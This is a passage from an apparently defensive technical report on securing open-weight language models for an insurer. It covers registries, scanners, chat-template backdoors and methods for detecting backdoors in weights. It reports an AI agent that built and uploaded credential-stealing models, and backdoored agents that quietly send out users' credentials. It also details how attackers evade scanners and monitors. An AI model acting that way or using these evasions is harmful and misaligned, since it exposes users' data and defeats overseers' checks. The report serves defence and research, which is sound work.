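Even with pinning, the insurer depends on the hub whenever a server downloads the model. An internal registry removes that dependence. One isolated machine downloads the pinned version, verifies it and copies it to storage that the insurer controls, where nobody can overwrite an existing version. The insurer signs the copy, and its production servers accept only models that come from the registry and carry the insurer's signature. The servers then need to check only one signer's identity, whether or not the original maker signed anything, and the model remains available if its publisher deletes it.

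Companies that already run a registry for ordinary software may be able to use it for models. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF, 2025) is developing a standard, ModelPack, for packaging models so that these registries can handle them. Red Hat also suggests having the system that starts programs on the servers refuse any model that has not passed verification.

### Checking again when the model loads

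After the one-time registry check, an administrator or an intruder could still change the files on the servers that store them. CoSAI recommends verifying the model after download and again immediately before the software loads it from disk into memory. Gan and Ghodsi would ideally check before every use because of the danger from insiders.

Even a short gap between checking a model file and loading it gives an attacker time to replace the file. Spoczynski and Melara warn about this gap, but their own sample code contains it. The code reads the file to compute the digest, then opens it again to load the model. If someone replaced the file between the two reads, the software would approve one model and run another. The program should load the same bytes it hashed, or the server should make the files read-only before the check and keep them read-only until loading finishes.

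A load-time check verifies the weights only when they are loaded, so a server that runs for three months without a restart checks them once in that time. Because Sentry works on weights already in GPU memory, an operator could in principle repeat its check without a restart. Otherwise, the insurer can schedule regular restarts.

A library upgrade may also alter how a model loads or calculates, even though the model's digest still matches. Modelstamp therefore saves a file next to each model that lists the digest, the Python version and the versions of relevant libraries. It checks whether all of these still match before loading the model. In Dhekne's tests of 14 set-ups, it reported every relevant change, such as a new version of the library that built the model, and no unrelated ones, even when six unrelated packages changed at once.

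Modelstamp won't load a model if its digest doesn't match, but by default it only warns if a library has changed. That is sensible because most upgrades are harmless and a version number can't show whether the model will behave differently. But the insurer could not rely on Modelstamp as it stands, because the nine packages it tracks are used mainly for statistics and traditional machine learning. It doesn't track PyTorch, the library behind most language models, or record GPU drivers. The insurer would need its own list, covering at least PyTorch, the model-serving software and the drivers.

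Dhekne also tested Modelstamp against eight attacks. It detected four, including a changed model with an unchanged manifest. It accepted the other four, as Dhekne had predicted. One was the replay. In two others the manifest was unsigned, and the attacker had either replaced it along with the model or edited its description. The fourth involved Modelstamp's optional protection, a secret key that the maker and the checker share. Anyone who can check a model with that key can also approve a fake one. With a digital signature, the insurer's servers would hold only the public key, so an intruder who broke into a server could not sign anything.

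### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes an intrusion into part of the company's production systems. The intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. When the disclosure was published, Hugging Face had called in outside investigators and was still working out whether the intrusion had affected any customer or partner data.

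The company says it verified that its own software packages and container images were clean. It also says it found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications. The second statement is weaker because it depends on how thoroughly the investigators looked and whether the intruder left traces. Nothing suggests it is wrong, but customers could not confirm it from the disclosure.

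Suppose the insurer had recorded the digests of its base model in May. After the disclosure, it could download the pinned version again and hash it. Matching digests would show that the hub was sending the same files as in May, regardless of what the investigators had found. If the digests differed, the insurer could compare the new files with its own copy to find out what had changed. If its servers loaded the model from an internal registry, nothing done at the hub in July could have altered the model they were running.

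The May digests would not help verify a model that the insurer first downloaded in July. If the maker had signed that model with a key kept away from the hub, the signature would show whether the files were the ones the maker released. Otherwise the insurer would need digests that someone else recorded before the break-in. The digests Hugging Face displays are weaker evidence here because they come from the same hub as the files.

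A reference digest recorded months before the announcement is much more useful than one recorded a few days before it, because the intruder might already have had access to the files when the later digest was recorded. The disclosure describes the intruder moving through several internal systems over a weekend but gives no exact date for the first entry.

An intruder with stolen credentials could also use a publisher's account to upload a new version that looks like a routine update. A customer who had pinned an earlier version would not receive it automatically. Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. If the insurer also kept its fine-tuned weights in a private repository on the hub, comparing them with its own signed digests would show whether anyone had changed them, but not whether anyone had read or copied them.

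## What can be hidden in a model package besides the weights?

Even a correctly signed model package can contain harmful files, so the insurer has to inspect the package before loading its base model. The weights take up nearly all the space, but some of the small files alongside them are programs or can start one.

| Part | What it does | What could go wrong | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hold the numbers the model has learned | Some formats run code on loading, and others can carry extra data | Restrict the formats; compare file lengths |
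| Tokenizer | Splits text into the tokens the model reads | It may come with its own code | Refuse the code |
| Configuration | Describes the model's structure | It can direct the loading software to code in the package | Read it; refuse the code |
| Optional code | Supports designs that standard software can't load | It can do anything the user's account can do | Refuse it, or read it first |
| Chat template | Turns a conversation into the text the model reads | It can add hidden instructions | Compare it with the maker's official copy |

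### Pickle, Safetensors and GGUF

A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding objects in the Python programming language. One instruction fetches a function by name and another calls it (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026, *ShadowPickle*). The function might normally be one that builds a table of numbers, but an attacker can replace it with one that runs system commands. Those commands run while the model is loading, before anyone has typed a question.

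Safetensors files contain no instructions. They have a header that lists the name, shape and position of each tensor (a block of weights), followed by the numbers themselves. According to Düzgün, the loader also rejects a file unless the listed tensors fill it exactly, which leaves no room for extra data at the end.

The GGUF format stores a model in one file: a header, a metadata section that includes the chat template, a table of tensors and then the weights. Volunteers make most GGUF versions of models. Loading the weights runs no code, but the chat template runs on every request. The loading software reads only the parts of the file that the header and table point to, so someone can add a whole program after the last tensor without affecting the model or causing a warning.

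The insurer can find such additions by comparing the file's actual length with its expected length. Suppose the weights section of a GGUF file starts at byte 6,000,000 and the last tensor ends 4,900,000,000 bytes after that. The file should be 4,906,000,000 bytes long, apart from a few bytes of padding. If it is 4,907,500,000 bytes long, about 1.5 million bytes don't belong to any tensor in the table.

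Comparing the lengths detects extra bytes whatever they contain. It would have exposed both of the models Düzgün describes, which had the same Windows program hidden at the end. In one, half a megabyte of filler followed the program, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would have missed it. In the other, the publisher had compressed the program, which removed the patterns that antivirus software looks for.

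A file of the right length can still contain hidden data. Düzgün cites a 2021 study in which researchers hid malware in the least significant digits of the weights. Data hidden there does nothing until another program extracts it, but the insurer could detect it only by comparing the weights with the maker's digests or signature.

A weight file can also be suspiciously small. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes a repository whose model should have had about 300 megabytes of weights, but whose weight file was 10.2 kilobytes. Loading the file gave an outsider remote control of the computer. People had downloaded it 108 times in three days, and none of the hub's scanners had detected it.

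The insurer's simplest policy is to accept weights only as Safetensors or GGUF. Since version 2.6, PyTorch, the library that loads many pickle files, has restricted by default what those files can do. This is a useful second barrier, but in tests Pradhan and colleagues got past both the restricted loader and a range of scanners. If a model exists only as a pickle, the insurer could convert it on an isolated machine that holds no passwords or claims data, and keep only the converted file.

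### Code that comes with the model

A ban on pickle covers only the weights, but some models also need their own Python code because standard software doesn't support their design. The configuration file gives the code's location. Hugging Face's transformers library runs this code only if the user sets an option to trust it.

ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises a report by the security company JFrog, which in November 2026 found a Hugging Face account that had tried several of these routes at once. It published a fake Llama model whose Python files stole passwords and other credentials from the computer that loaded it. Two pickle files contained the same code, and the chat template tried to run code of its own. PyTorch's default setting would have blocked the pickles. The transformers library would have blocked the template,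 because it runs templates in a sandbox isolated from the rest of the computer, but some model-serving programs have no such sandbox. The Python files would have run for anyone who had switched on the trust option.

Five hours later, the same account published a second model with no weights at all. Hugging Face's scanners gave no warning, and a scanner that looks for dangerous pickles would have had nothing to check. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the models. The agent's first test sent its own keys to a public repository, which helped the investigators. However, an attacker with an agent can produce new variants with little effort.

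Refusing packaged code doesn't protect someone who runs it by hand. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that imitated an OpenAI release, copying its description almost word for word. It included a script that downloaded and ran information-stealing malware on Windows. It was among the most popular repositories on Hugging Face, with over 200,000 downloads, before the site removed it.

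The insurer should choose a base model that works with the trust option off. If it needs a model with custom code, someone has to review that code, and review it again whenever it changes. ThreatRoundup also recommends letting servers download from the hub but not upload to it. This would have stopped the JFrog malware from delivering the data it stole, because it uploaded that data to the attacker's own Hugging Face repository.

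### How often scanners are wrong

Static scanners examine a model file without loading it. Most look for the names of functions that a pickle shouldn't need, using a list of either forbidden or permitted functions. Ali and Case compared five static scanners with two tools that load the model and monitor what it does. They developed one of those two tools, ModelShield.

| Tool | Malicious files found, out of 84 | Harmless files flagged, out of 252 | Malicious Hugging Face models found, out of 41 |
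|---|---|---|---|
| PickleBall (static) | 84 | 51 | Not reported |
| ModelScan (static) | 75 | 16 | 12 |
| PickleScan (static) | 79 | 16 | 23 |
| Fickling (static) | 2 | 252 | 33 |
| ModelAudit (static) | 82 | 91 | 38 |
| DynaHug (runs the model) | 84 | 252 | 5 at most |
| ModelShield (runs the model) | 47 | 0 | 41 |

Each set of files favours a different tool. PickleBall's developers published the set used for the first two columns of figures, and the 41 models in the last column are those ModelShield itself detected among 105,000 recent uploads. Even so, the table shows how much a scanner's performance depends on the files it scans. Fickling found 2% of the malicious files in the first set and 80% in the second, mainly because it can't read the PyTorch archives common in the first. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, found 94% in the first set and 56% in the second.

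Whether a scanner detects malicious code can depend on how the code is packaged. Ali and Case packaged a program that reads a private key in ten ways, and no static scanner caught more than five of the versions. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that PickleScan on Hugging Face recognised a malicious pickle under some file extensions but labelled the same file "not a pickle" under others. In the same tests, the hub's scanners from JFrog and Protect AI both warned about harmless models because the models contained a type of component that can also carry code.

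False alarms are a serious problem for a model hub because malicious models are rare. Ali and Case ran all the static scanners on 10,000 models, and at least one scanner flagged 565 of them. Only eight of the flagged models, about one in 71, were malicious. ModelShield detected five of those eight.

ModelShield loads each model in an isolated process, gives it an artificial input and records every request to the operating system. It reports a model only if the requests together do something harmful, such as reading a private key and then sending data to an outside address. This explains why it flagged no harmless files and why it missed 37 of the 84 malicious ones. Of those 37, 23 ran but did nothing harmful, and 16 of these only printed some text. Others needed Windows or software that the test machine lacked. A more worrying weakness, which Ali and Case acknowledge, is that a program that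 waits for a certain input or date may do nothing during the test. Half of the models took 12.3 seconds or less, so the insurer could have time to run both kinds of tool.

False alarms are much less of a problem for the insurer than for a hub, because the insurer has only one base model to check and can investigate every warning. It should give little weight to a clean result, particularly for the chat template, which most of these tools don't examine.

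### A few extra lines in the chat template

A template can do harm without running any forbidden code. It controls what text reaches the model, so an attacker only has to make it add an instruction. The sandbox that blocked the template in the JFrog case would not stop this, because templates normally add text.

*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of chat-template backdoors on 18 open-weight models from seven families. The attack added fewer than ten lines to each template and left the weights unchanged. When the user's message contained a trigger phrase, the template added a hidden instruction to give plausible but wrong answers. Average accuracy on 500 factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. The drop was largest for Llama-3.1-70B, from 97% to 0.2%, and smallest for Qwen3-4B, from 90% to 68%. Models that followed instructions more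 faithfully were generally easier to misuse. Repeating the attack on three of the models with four serving programs gave similar results, as the researchers expected, because all four run the template before the model receives any input.

Without the trigger, the altered template produces the same text as the original, so ordinary tests are no better at revealing it than at revealing a backdoor in the weights. A guardrail that checks incoming claims wouldn't detect the instruction either, because the template adds it after the check. A guardrail on the output might still flag a strange answer, but it is unlikely to flag "pay this claim", which is a normal answer from a claims model.

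*BadTemplate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack closer to the insurer's case, in which the hidden instruction makes the model put any text containing a trigger into a category the attacker chose. On two tasks with two categories each, Llama-3.1-70B put texts containing a trigger word into the attacker's category at least 99.6% of the time, though that category was correct for half of those texts. With five or more categories, the attack was less reliable on this model, and it worked only 36% of the time on a set of product reviews.

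Both groups found that Hugging Face's scans missed their altered templates. Fogel and colleagues reported the problem to the company in June 2025. Hugging Face replied that it wasn't a vulnerability in its system, and LM Studio, which makes software for running models, said users are responsible for reviewing what they download.

Wang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, whether templates contained harmful instructions. They showed it each of 40 altered templates five times. It flagged five of the 40 at least once, for a total of 15 flags in 200 readings, and never flagged a clean template. It probably missed the rest because a rule for sorting text into categories looks harmless out of context. A newer model might do better, especially if the prompt explained what the template was for.

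Comparing the template with the maker's official copy is much more reliable, because any change shows up whether or not it looks harmful. Fogel and colleagues published a small tool that extracts the templates from two GGUF files and compares their SHA-256 digests. If the digests differ, the tool lists the changed lines, gives a similarity score, and can stop an automated release.

The insurer needs a trusted, official copy of the template for the same version of the model, from the maker's own repository rather than from whoever converted the files. If the package uses Safetensors, the template is usually in a separate text file, which the insurer can compare directly with the official copy. Some serving programs also accept a template file at start-up, so the insurer could supply the official one and ignore the one in the GGUF file.

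Fogel and colleagues doubt that this comparison is practical on a large scale. Companies often customise templates, for example to add their own standing instructions, and every such change would cause a false alarm. This is a strong objection for a hub but a weak one for the insurer, which has only one template to review. If the insurer customises it, a second person can approve the new version, which then becomes the reference for later checks.

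For hubs, the researchers instead suggest scanning templates for the steps a backdoor normally takes: going through the messages, testing the user's text for a particular string and then adding a system-level instruction. Each step has legitimate uses, but the combination is suspicious if the added text also contains commanding language or a web address. Such a scanner would have caught both poisoned files the researchers considered. An attacker who expected it could hide the pattern by disguising the string or spreading out the steps, without changing how the template behaves.

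A hub could also have people read every distinct template, starting with those that appear in only one repository. In April 2026, Hugging Face held over 1.8 million GGUF files but only 3,130 distinct templates, according to Fogel and colleagues.

### Templates that change after the first check

The five malicious models that Düzgün found on Hugging Face came from two publishers. One publisher's template contained an instruction, activated by a trigger phrase, for coding agents to download and run a script. The other publisher uploaded the two models with the hidden Windows program first, and added the command that unpacks it to the models' templates days later, on 26 November 2026, the day of the scan.

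Anyone who compared the template with the official one before 26 November would have found nothing wrong. Checking the file length would have exposed the program from the first day, because it was already in the file. Düzgün's download count includes copies made before that date, so some users may have an inactive version. They would be at risk if they had not pinned that version and their software fetched the update automatically. The insurer should therefore check both the template and the file length of each newly pinned version.

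Düzgün also publishes gguf-radar, the detection tool that the article recommends, and so has an interest in drawing attention to the threat. The tool is open source and the article lists technical signs of the malware, so other researchers can check the findings. gguf-radar detects altered templates and hidden bytes, and it can also write a clean copy of a GGUF file with the same weights. The copy has a different digest, so the insurer should verify any signature on the original and then add its own signature to the copy.

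The total of five is a poor estimate of how many malicious models the hub holds, since all five were GGUF files. Ali and Case, who looked mainly at formats that can run code, found about one malicious model in every 2,600 recent uploads to Hugging Face. They describe only two of the 41 malicious models they found as real-world malware, and many of the others may have been demonstrations by researchers. By August 2026, they had scanned another 224,164 models and found 105 more malicious ones, and they again classed two as real-world malware. One of those had 126 downloads within an hour of its upload, so an insurer that waits a few days before using a newly published model gives others time to find any malware first.

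## Can a backdoor in the weights be detected?

Researchers can find many of the backdoors they plant in test models, but no method can show that a model has no backdoors. The chance of finding one depends on what the owner can compare the model with, and on whether the attacker controlled the training or only some of the data.

### Why acceptance tests miss a backdoor

The backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining data rarely worked at first, because the model had not yet learned the conversation format that agents use. The developer's clean training then taught it that format. In the largest model, the backdoor was close to its final strength after the first of three rounds of this training. A developer who tested the model straight after pretraining would have seen little of the attack, even if they knew the trigger.

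When the researchers removed the trigger from their test requests, the poisoned models produced the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of samples at any stage. At that rate, a tester needs about 5,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing the command once, and then has to recognise it. Ability tests after the last round didn't help either, because the largest poisoned agents got the first token of the correct command right 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean agent.

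*SilentCall* describes a backdoor that a publisher adds during fine-tuning, triggered by the year in the system prompt. When that year was the chosen one or later, the backdoored agents sent the user's credentials to an outside address on at least 99.6% of requests, and their replies did not mention it. On 18 standard benchmarks, the poisoned versions of an 8-billion-parameter model averaged within 0.6 percentage points of the original. Four tests of safety and truthfulness also did not distinguish the poisoned models from a clean fine-tuned one. Benchmarks average over ordinary inputs, on which the poisoned model behaves like the clean one.

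An insurer that tests on last year's claims would therefore miss a backdoor set to trigger next year. Ordinary tests can still catch a careless attacker. In *SilentCall*, 20 of the 27 backdoored models trained on more poisoned examples than clean ones misbehaved on more than 2% of requests without the trigger, compared with 5 of the 36 trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones.

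### What the owner needs to have

The insurer can compare a model's digests with those of the maker's release to detect any later alteration, without needing a backdoor scanner. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, planted a backdoor in the model Phi-2 by changing about 0.0002% of its parameters, or some 5,600 out of 2.78 billion. Comparing digests would reveal even that change. Scanning is for the harder case, in which the weights are exactly what the training produced.

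| What the owner has | What the owner can try | Does the insurer have it? |
|---|---|---|
| The suspect model alone | Search for triggers; provoke odd behaviour; watch the model's internal activity | Yes, for the base model and its own fine-tuned one |
| A clean model to compare it with | Compare weights, internal activity or outputs | For the fine-tuned model, if it trusts the base |
| The training data and the training settings | Search the data; train a clean twin of the model | For its own fine-tuning only |

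Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model shows only what fine-tuning changed, so it misses any backdoor that was already in the base.

### Searching for the trigger

Trigger reconstruction is the search for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. One method is optimisation, in which a program starts with a few arbitrary tokens, calculates which replacement would make the bad answer more likely, makes that replacement and repeats.

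In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters to compare such methods. They assume the defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean reference model and doesn't know the trigger. Three optimisation methods never recovered the planted trigger. Instead, they kept finding jailbreaks, text that makes a model ignore its safety training whether or not it has a backdoor.

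Testing a list of candidate triggers did much better. The researchers inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the bad behaviour followed. This recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective. But the list consisted of about 24,000 random tokens plus the planted trigger, and the researchers inserted each one at the position used in training. The experiment shows that a real trigger stands out once it is on the list, but not that an owner would have put it there. An owner can try every token in a vocabulary of 50,000, but a two-token trigger would mean searching 2.5 billion pairs. One type of backdoor in the collection has no trigger words and makes the model disparage a certain person whenever they are the subject.

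The look-up still suits the insurer because it knows which error to look for, a payment that should have been a referral, and can recognise it from one word of output. It could insert each of 50,000 tokens into 150 claims that should be referred to a person, and see which tokens turn referrals into payments. That takes 7.5 million short runs, or about 21 hours at 100 runs a second. The search may not need to include the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also set off the backdoors it tested, and that their position in the prompt made little difference.

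Microsoft's *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that assumes less and doesn't require the owner to know the backdoor's behaviour in advance. Models tend to memorise some of their poisoned training examples, so the scanner gets the model to repeat fragments of them. It then tests the fragments for two signs of a trigger: a shift in the model's outputs and an unusual concentration of its attention. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) treats this scanner as the best of those that run the model, and reports that it detected 36 of 41 backdoored models (88%) with no false alarms.

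A record of no false alarms is stronger evidence when the scanner has been tested on more clean models. Suppose it was tested on 13 and flagged none. If the true false-positive rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)¹³, which falls to 5% when p is about 21%. A rate as high as 21% would therefore still be consistent with the result at 95% confidence. To bring that limit down to 1%, the scanner would have to test about 300 clean models without a false alarm. If one model in 100 has a backdoor and the false-positive rate is 21%, only about one flagged model in 24 has a backdoor.

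The method also fails when the model has memorised little poisoned data. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tried a version of the method's extraction step on six backdoored models. They ranked 72,558 tokens by how much more often the backdoored model produced them than its base model did, and no trigger ranked higher than 2,950th.

Tanveer combined several kinds of check in one scanner and ran it on 22 models. The scanner labelled four of the five backdoored models as backdoored, and rated the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious". Such a tool can point investigators to a backdoored model, but the insurer could not use it to approve models.

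### Provoking the behaviour

A behavioural audit is meant to elicit hidden behaviour rather than measure average quality, as an ordinary test does. *SilentCall* proposes an audit that varies the context, the available tools and the sampling settings, probes further wherever the model's behaviour starts to shift, and judges the model by its actions. How to build such an audit is still an open question.

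One simple version raises the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose unlikely words more often. At a temperature of 2.0, *SilentCall*'s poisoned agents made the hidden tool call on 2–4% of requests that lacked the trigger. The clean fine-tuned model never made it in 12,000 trials. The researchers could recognise the call because they had planted it, but the insurer would be looking for the word "pay", which a clean claims model also produces, and more erratically at high temperature.

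For agents, the owner can also check each action before it runs. *SilentCall*'s monitor passed every tool call through a small classifier and sent the most suspicious ones to a language model, which judged whether the user's request justified them. The monitor caught every malicious call and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate ones. However, all the malicious calls contained the same command, so the test doesn't show how well the monitor would catch others.

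Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, points out that a trigger could also be a tool's description, a set of permissions or something that builds up over several messages, so testing a model in a chat window can't certify it for use in a different system. The insurer should audit the complete service, with its own template and system prompt. It could take 500 claims that should be referred to a person and change one detail at a time, such as the date, the repair shop, the language or the layout. Any change that turns many referrals into payments needs an explanation. The test covers only the details the insurer thinks to vary.

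### Watching the model's activations

As a model processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained on these activations. To build one, the owner records activations for two contrasting sets of prompts and finds the direction that best separates the sets. The probe then measures how far each new input's activations lie along that direction. Matsuoka cites probes on backdoored models that ranked a triggered prompt above an ordinary one more than 99% of the time. Petrowitsch and colleagues say that the owner needs some idea of the backdoor's behaviour to choose the contrasting prompts.

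A probe can recognise a trigger without identifying the mechanism that causes the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch language after a trigger. Some internal features separated triggered from ordinary prompts almost perfectly, but they did not necessarily control the switch.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, looked for a single feature in the difference between a base model's activations and a fine-tuned one's. The best feature flagged 25% of the 500 inputs that contained the trigger and none of the clean ones. No feature could have scored higher, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on its top 5% of inputs, or 125 out of 2,500. However, Kumar chose the best feature by checking which inputs were triggered, and an owner who doesn't know the trigger can't do that.

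A probe also works only when the trigger appears in an input. The insurer could use one to flag suspicious incoming claims, but it can't show before deployment that a model has no backdoor.

### Comparing the model with a clean one

Khilar's method reads a trigger from the weights of a fine-tuned model without running that model:

1. Subtract the weights of a clean model, fine-tuned from the same base, from the suspect's weights. Call the difference in one block of weights ΔW.
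2. For each token in the vocabulary, take the list of numbers x that represents it when it reaches that block in the base model. Calculate the length of ΔW·x, which is large if the suspect reacts to the token in a new way.
3. Do the same for pairs of clean fine-tuned models to find the token's usual result, μ, and its usual spread, s.
4. Score the token as z = (‖ΔW·x‖ − μ) / s, and keep its highest score across the early layers.
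5. Report the word or word fragment with the highest score.

Step 3 is essential because all fine-tuning of a given base model tends to amplify the same tokens. Without this correction, the rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. With it, the top candidate out of about 50,000 tokens was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. Someone who finds one word of a two-word trigger can guess the other and test the guesses.

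The same score can flag a model as backdoored without identifying the trigger. At first this produced false alarms on two of six clean models, which Khilar had trained at a different learning rate. After Khilar rescaled the differences, none of the six caused a false alarm, but by the calculation above, the false-positive rate could still be as high as 39%. None of the models had more than about 500 million parameters.

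Petrowitsch and colleagues compared several methods on five backdoors in one 4-billion-parameter model. Most of the methods are meant to name the hidden behaviour. The weight-based ones find the main directions in which the changed weights push the model's internal state, and translate each direction into words. The best one included a word for the hidden behaviour in its first ten words in 11 of 12 settings. For three of the five backdoors, comparing the outputs of the original and changed models on ordinary text worked about as well.

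They also trained a clean control for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The controls exposed a problem with their separate method for finding triggers. It ranked the trigger first or second for three of the backdoors, but also ranked it high for their controls. A high rank shows that the model has learned to recognise a phrase, and someone still has to test whether the phrase does any harm. Methods that name the behaviour would be less useful to the insurer, because any claims model learns to output "pay" and "refer".

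In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) need only a clean public model, which may come from a different family than the suspect model. They fine-tune it to copy the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the copy learns the normal behaviour but not the hidden behaviour. They then run both models on 518 groups of ten prompts and rank the groups by how much the models still differ.

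In one test, the suspect model misbehaved when a user enthusiastically praised Harry Potter. None of the 518 groups of prompts did that, but the group that merely mentioned Harry Potter ranked first. The method's main attraction is that prompts close in meaning to the trigger also stand out, so an auditor can work towards the trigger from them. Across eight backdoored models of about 7 billion parameters, the rankings were clearly better than chance. The paper's cut-off is the top 5%, so the auditor still has to read about 26 groups for any model, including a clean one. The researchers don't expect the method to locate a trigger that is an arbitrary string, because no prompts are close to it in meaning.

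*SilentCall*'s weight audit compares the poisoned model with a clean twin, trained with the same settings on the same data minus the poison. The poisoned model's weights had drifted 2.2 times as far from the base model as the twin's had at 4 billion parameters, and 1.5 times as far at 8 billion. Without a twin, the amount of drift is little evidence of poisoning, because the clean 8-billion-parameter model had drifted about four times as far as the poisoned 4-billion-parameter one.

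All these experiments poisoned a far larger share of the training data than in the insurer's case, where 250 poisoned claims would be 0.25%. The trigger appeared in 12.5% of Khilar's training examples and in about 5% of those for the four backdoors that Haselhorst and colleagues trained themselves. Petrowitsch and colleagues used 20–50%, and warn that the legitimate changes could hide the effect of a smaller share.

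### When the attacker knows the detector

An attacker who knows about the token look-up can choose a longer trigger to evade it. One who expects Microsoft's scanner can word every poisoned record differently, which should leave less for the model to memorise. *SilentCall* tried to counter high-temperature sampling with extra training that penalised the hidden call on ordinary requests. In the smaller model, this lowered the leak at the highest temperature from 3.0% to 2.1%, so the probe became weaker but still worked. The weight audit depends on knowing how the publisher trained the model, and the publisher can lie about that.

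Khilar built attacks on the method for reading triggers and published the ones that succeeded. One attack left the early layers unchanged during the poisoned training, then made random changes of a normal size to them. Another added the detector's score to the training objective as a penalty. Khilar tried each attack on eight models. The method didn't recover the trigger from any of them, and the backdoor still worked every time. In all eight models trained with the penalty, the trigger still had the top score somewhere in the scanned layers, so a longer list of candidates might have included it, though with more false leads.

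Petrowitsch and colleagues found that different evasions defeat different methods. The hidden behaviour in this case was a habit of bringing up whales, and the table gives the best rank of any word for it.

| Method | Ordinary backdoor | Trained to hide the words on ordinary text | Internal units reordered | Only the input-reading weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare weights | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
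| Compare activations | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
| Compare outputs | 1 | 8,582 | 1 | 1 |

They advise auditors to use more than one kind of method, but that helps only against an attacker who uses a single evasion. An attacker who has already trained a model to hide the words can also reorder its internal units without changing anything it computes, and all three methods would then do badly. An auditor could probably undo the reordering by matching each unit to the most similar one in the base model.

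Haselhorst and colleagues trained the Harry Potter backdoor with a penalty for differing from the clean model. Under one of the mildest penalties, the telltale group fell from 1st to 31st out of 518, and the backdoor still worked 48% of the time. That might be enough for a fraudster who can submit a second claim. The researchers conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal their method relies on without sacrificing the backdoor, but their figures support only a weaker claim. They also tested this on only one backdoor.

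Most of these evasions require control over training. A data supplier can't freeze layers, add a penalty or reorder units in a model that the insurer trains itself. The detectors should therefore work better on the insurer's own fine-tuned model than these results suggest, and worse on a model from a dishonest publisher.

### Backdoors that are provably undetectable

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that some backdoors are undetectable even to an auditor who has all the weights. Undetectable here has a precise meaning: no program that runs in a reasonable time can tell the backdoored network from an honest one noticeably better than by guessing. Their proof covers two kinds of small, two-layer network, and works roughly as follows:

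1. In these networks, the weights of the first layer are random numbers that training never changes.
2. The attacker draws those numbers from a distribution that looks like ordinary noise but has a faint pattern along a secret direction.
3. Training of the second layer then goes ahead as usual.
4. An attacker who knows the secret direction can make a small change to an input that changes the network's answer.
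5. A program that could tell the patterned numbers from ordinary noise would also solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve.

The two problems, one for each kind of network, are continuous learning with errors and sparse principal component analysis. Both involve finding a hidden pattern in high-dimensional noise. If either turned out to be easy, the proof for that kind of network would fail. Khilar notes that the result also rules out finding the trigger, because finding a working trigger would show that the backdoor exists. Later work extended undetectability to some image models and showed that, in certain networks, a backdoor can be hidden even from auditors with unlimited computing power.

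The theorem concerns attackers who construct the weights themselves. A supplier who can only slip records into a dataset must instead rely on training to install the backdoor. Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that training can install only a trigger rule it can learn from examples, and that an auditor with the weights can reconstruct any such rule. Khilar's 14 recoveries fit that argument but don't prove it.

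The theorem also concerns what an attacker could do, which real attackers may not bother to do. Tanveer's backdoor took 332 seconds to plant and left visible marks in the weights. A scanner that finds simple backdoors like this one forces attackers to use methods that require more skill and access. In the insurer's case, the theorem's assumptions best fit a dishonest maker of the base model. The insurer's data supplier is in a much weaker position to carry out such an attack.

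### Removing a backdoor

If a scan of the fine-tuned model finds a working trigger, the insurer's safest course is to discard those weights, remove the suspect source from the training data and fine-tune the base model again. If the trigger also works on the base model, the insurer needs a different base model.

Repair is less certain. Three rounds of clean training did not remove the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted. Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time, so the scanned weights contained a trace of the trigger but were not what made the backdoor work. A narrow edit based on the recovered token did remove it. *LLM Forensics* likewise suppressed the language switch by disabling certain internal features. Both repairs depend on knowing at least part of the trigger. Because related words can set off the same backdoor,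 the insurer should test a repaired model on both the original trigger and variations of it.

### What the insurer can do without the maker

For the model it fine-tuned, the insurer can do nearly all the testing on its own servers. The token look-up takes about a day. Khilar's comparison needs six clean models fine-tuned from the same base, but they don't have to concern insurance, so the insurer can train them on public data it trusts. It can also train a second version of its own model without the 20,000 records that its supplier typed up, and compare how far the two versions have drifted from the base. Removing any records could also change the drift, so the insurer should train a few more versions that each leave out 20,000 of its own records, to see how much drift the missing data alone explains.

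For the base model, the insurer can run the look-up and the behavioural audit. It can also use the method of Haselhorst and colleagues with another maker's model as the clean copy, although models from different makers will give different answers to some prompts even when neither has a backdoor.

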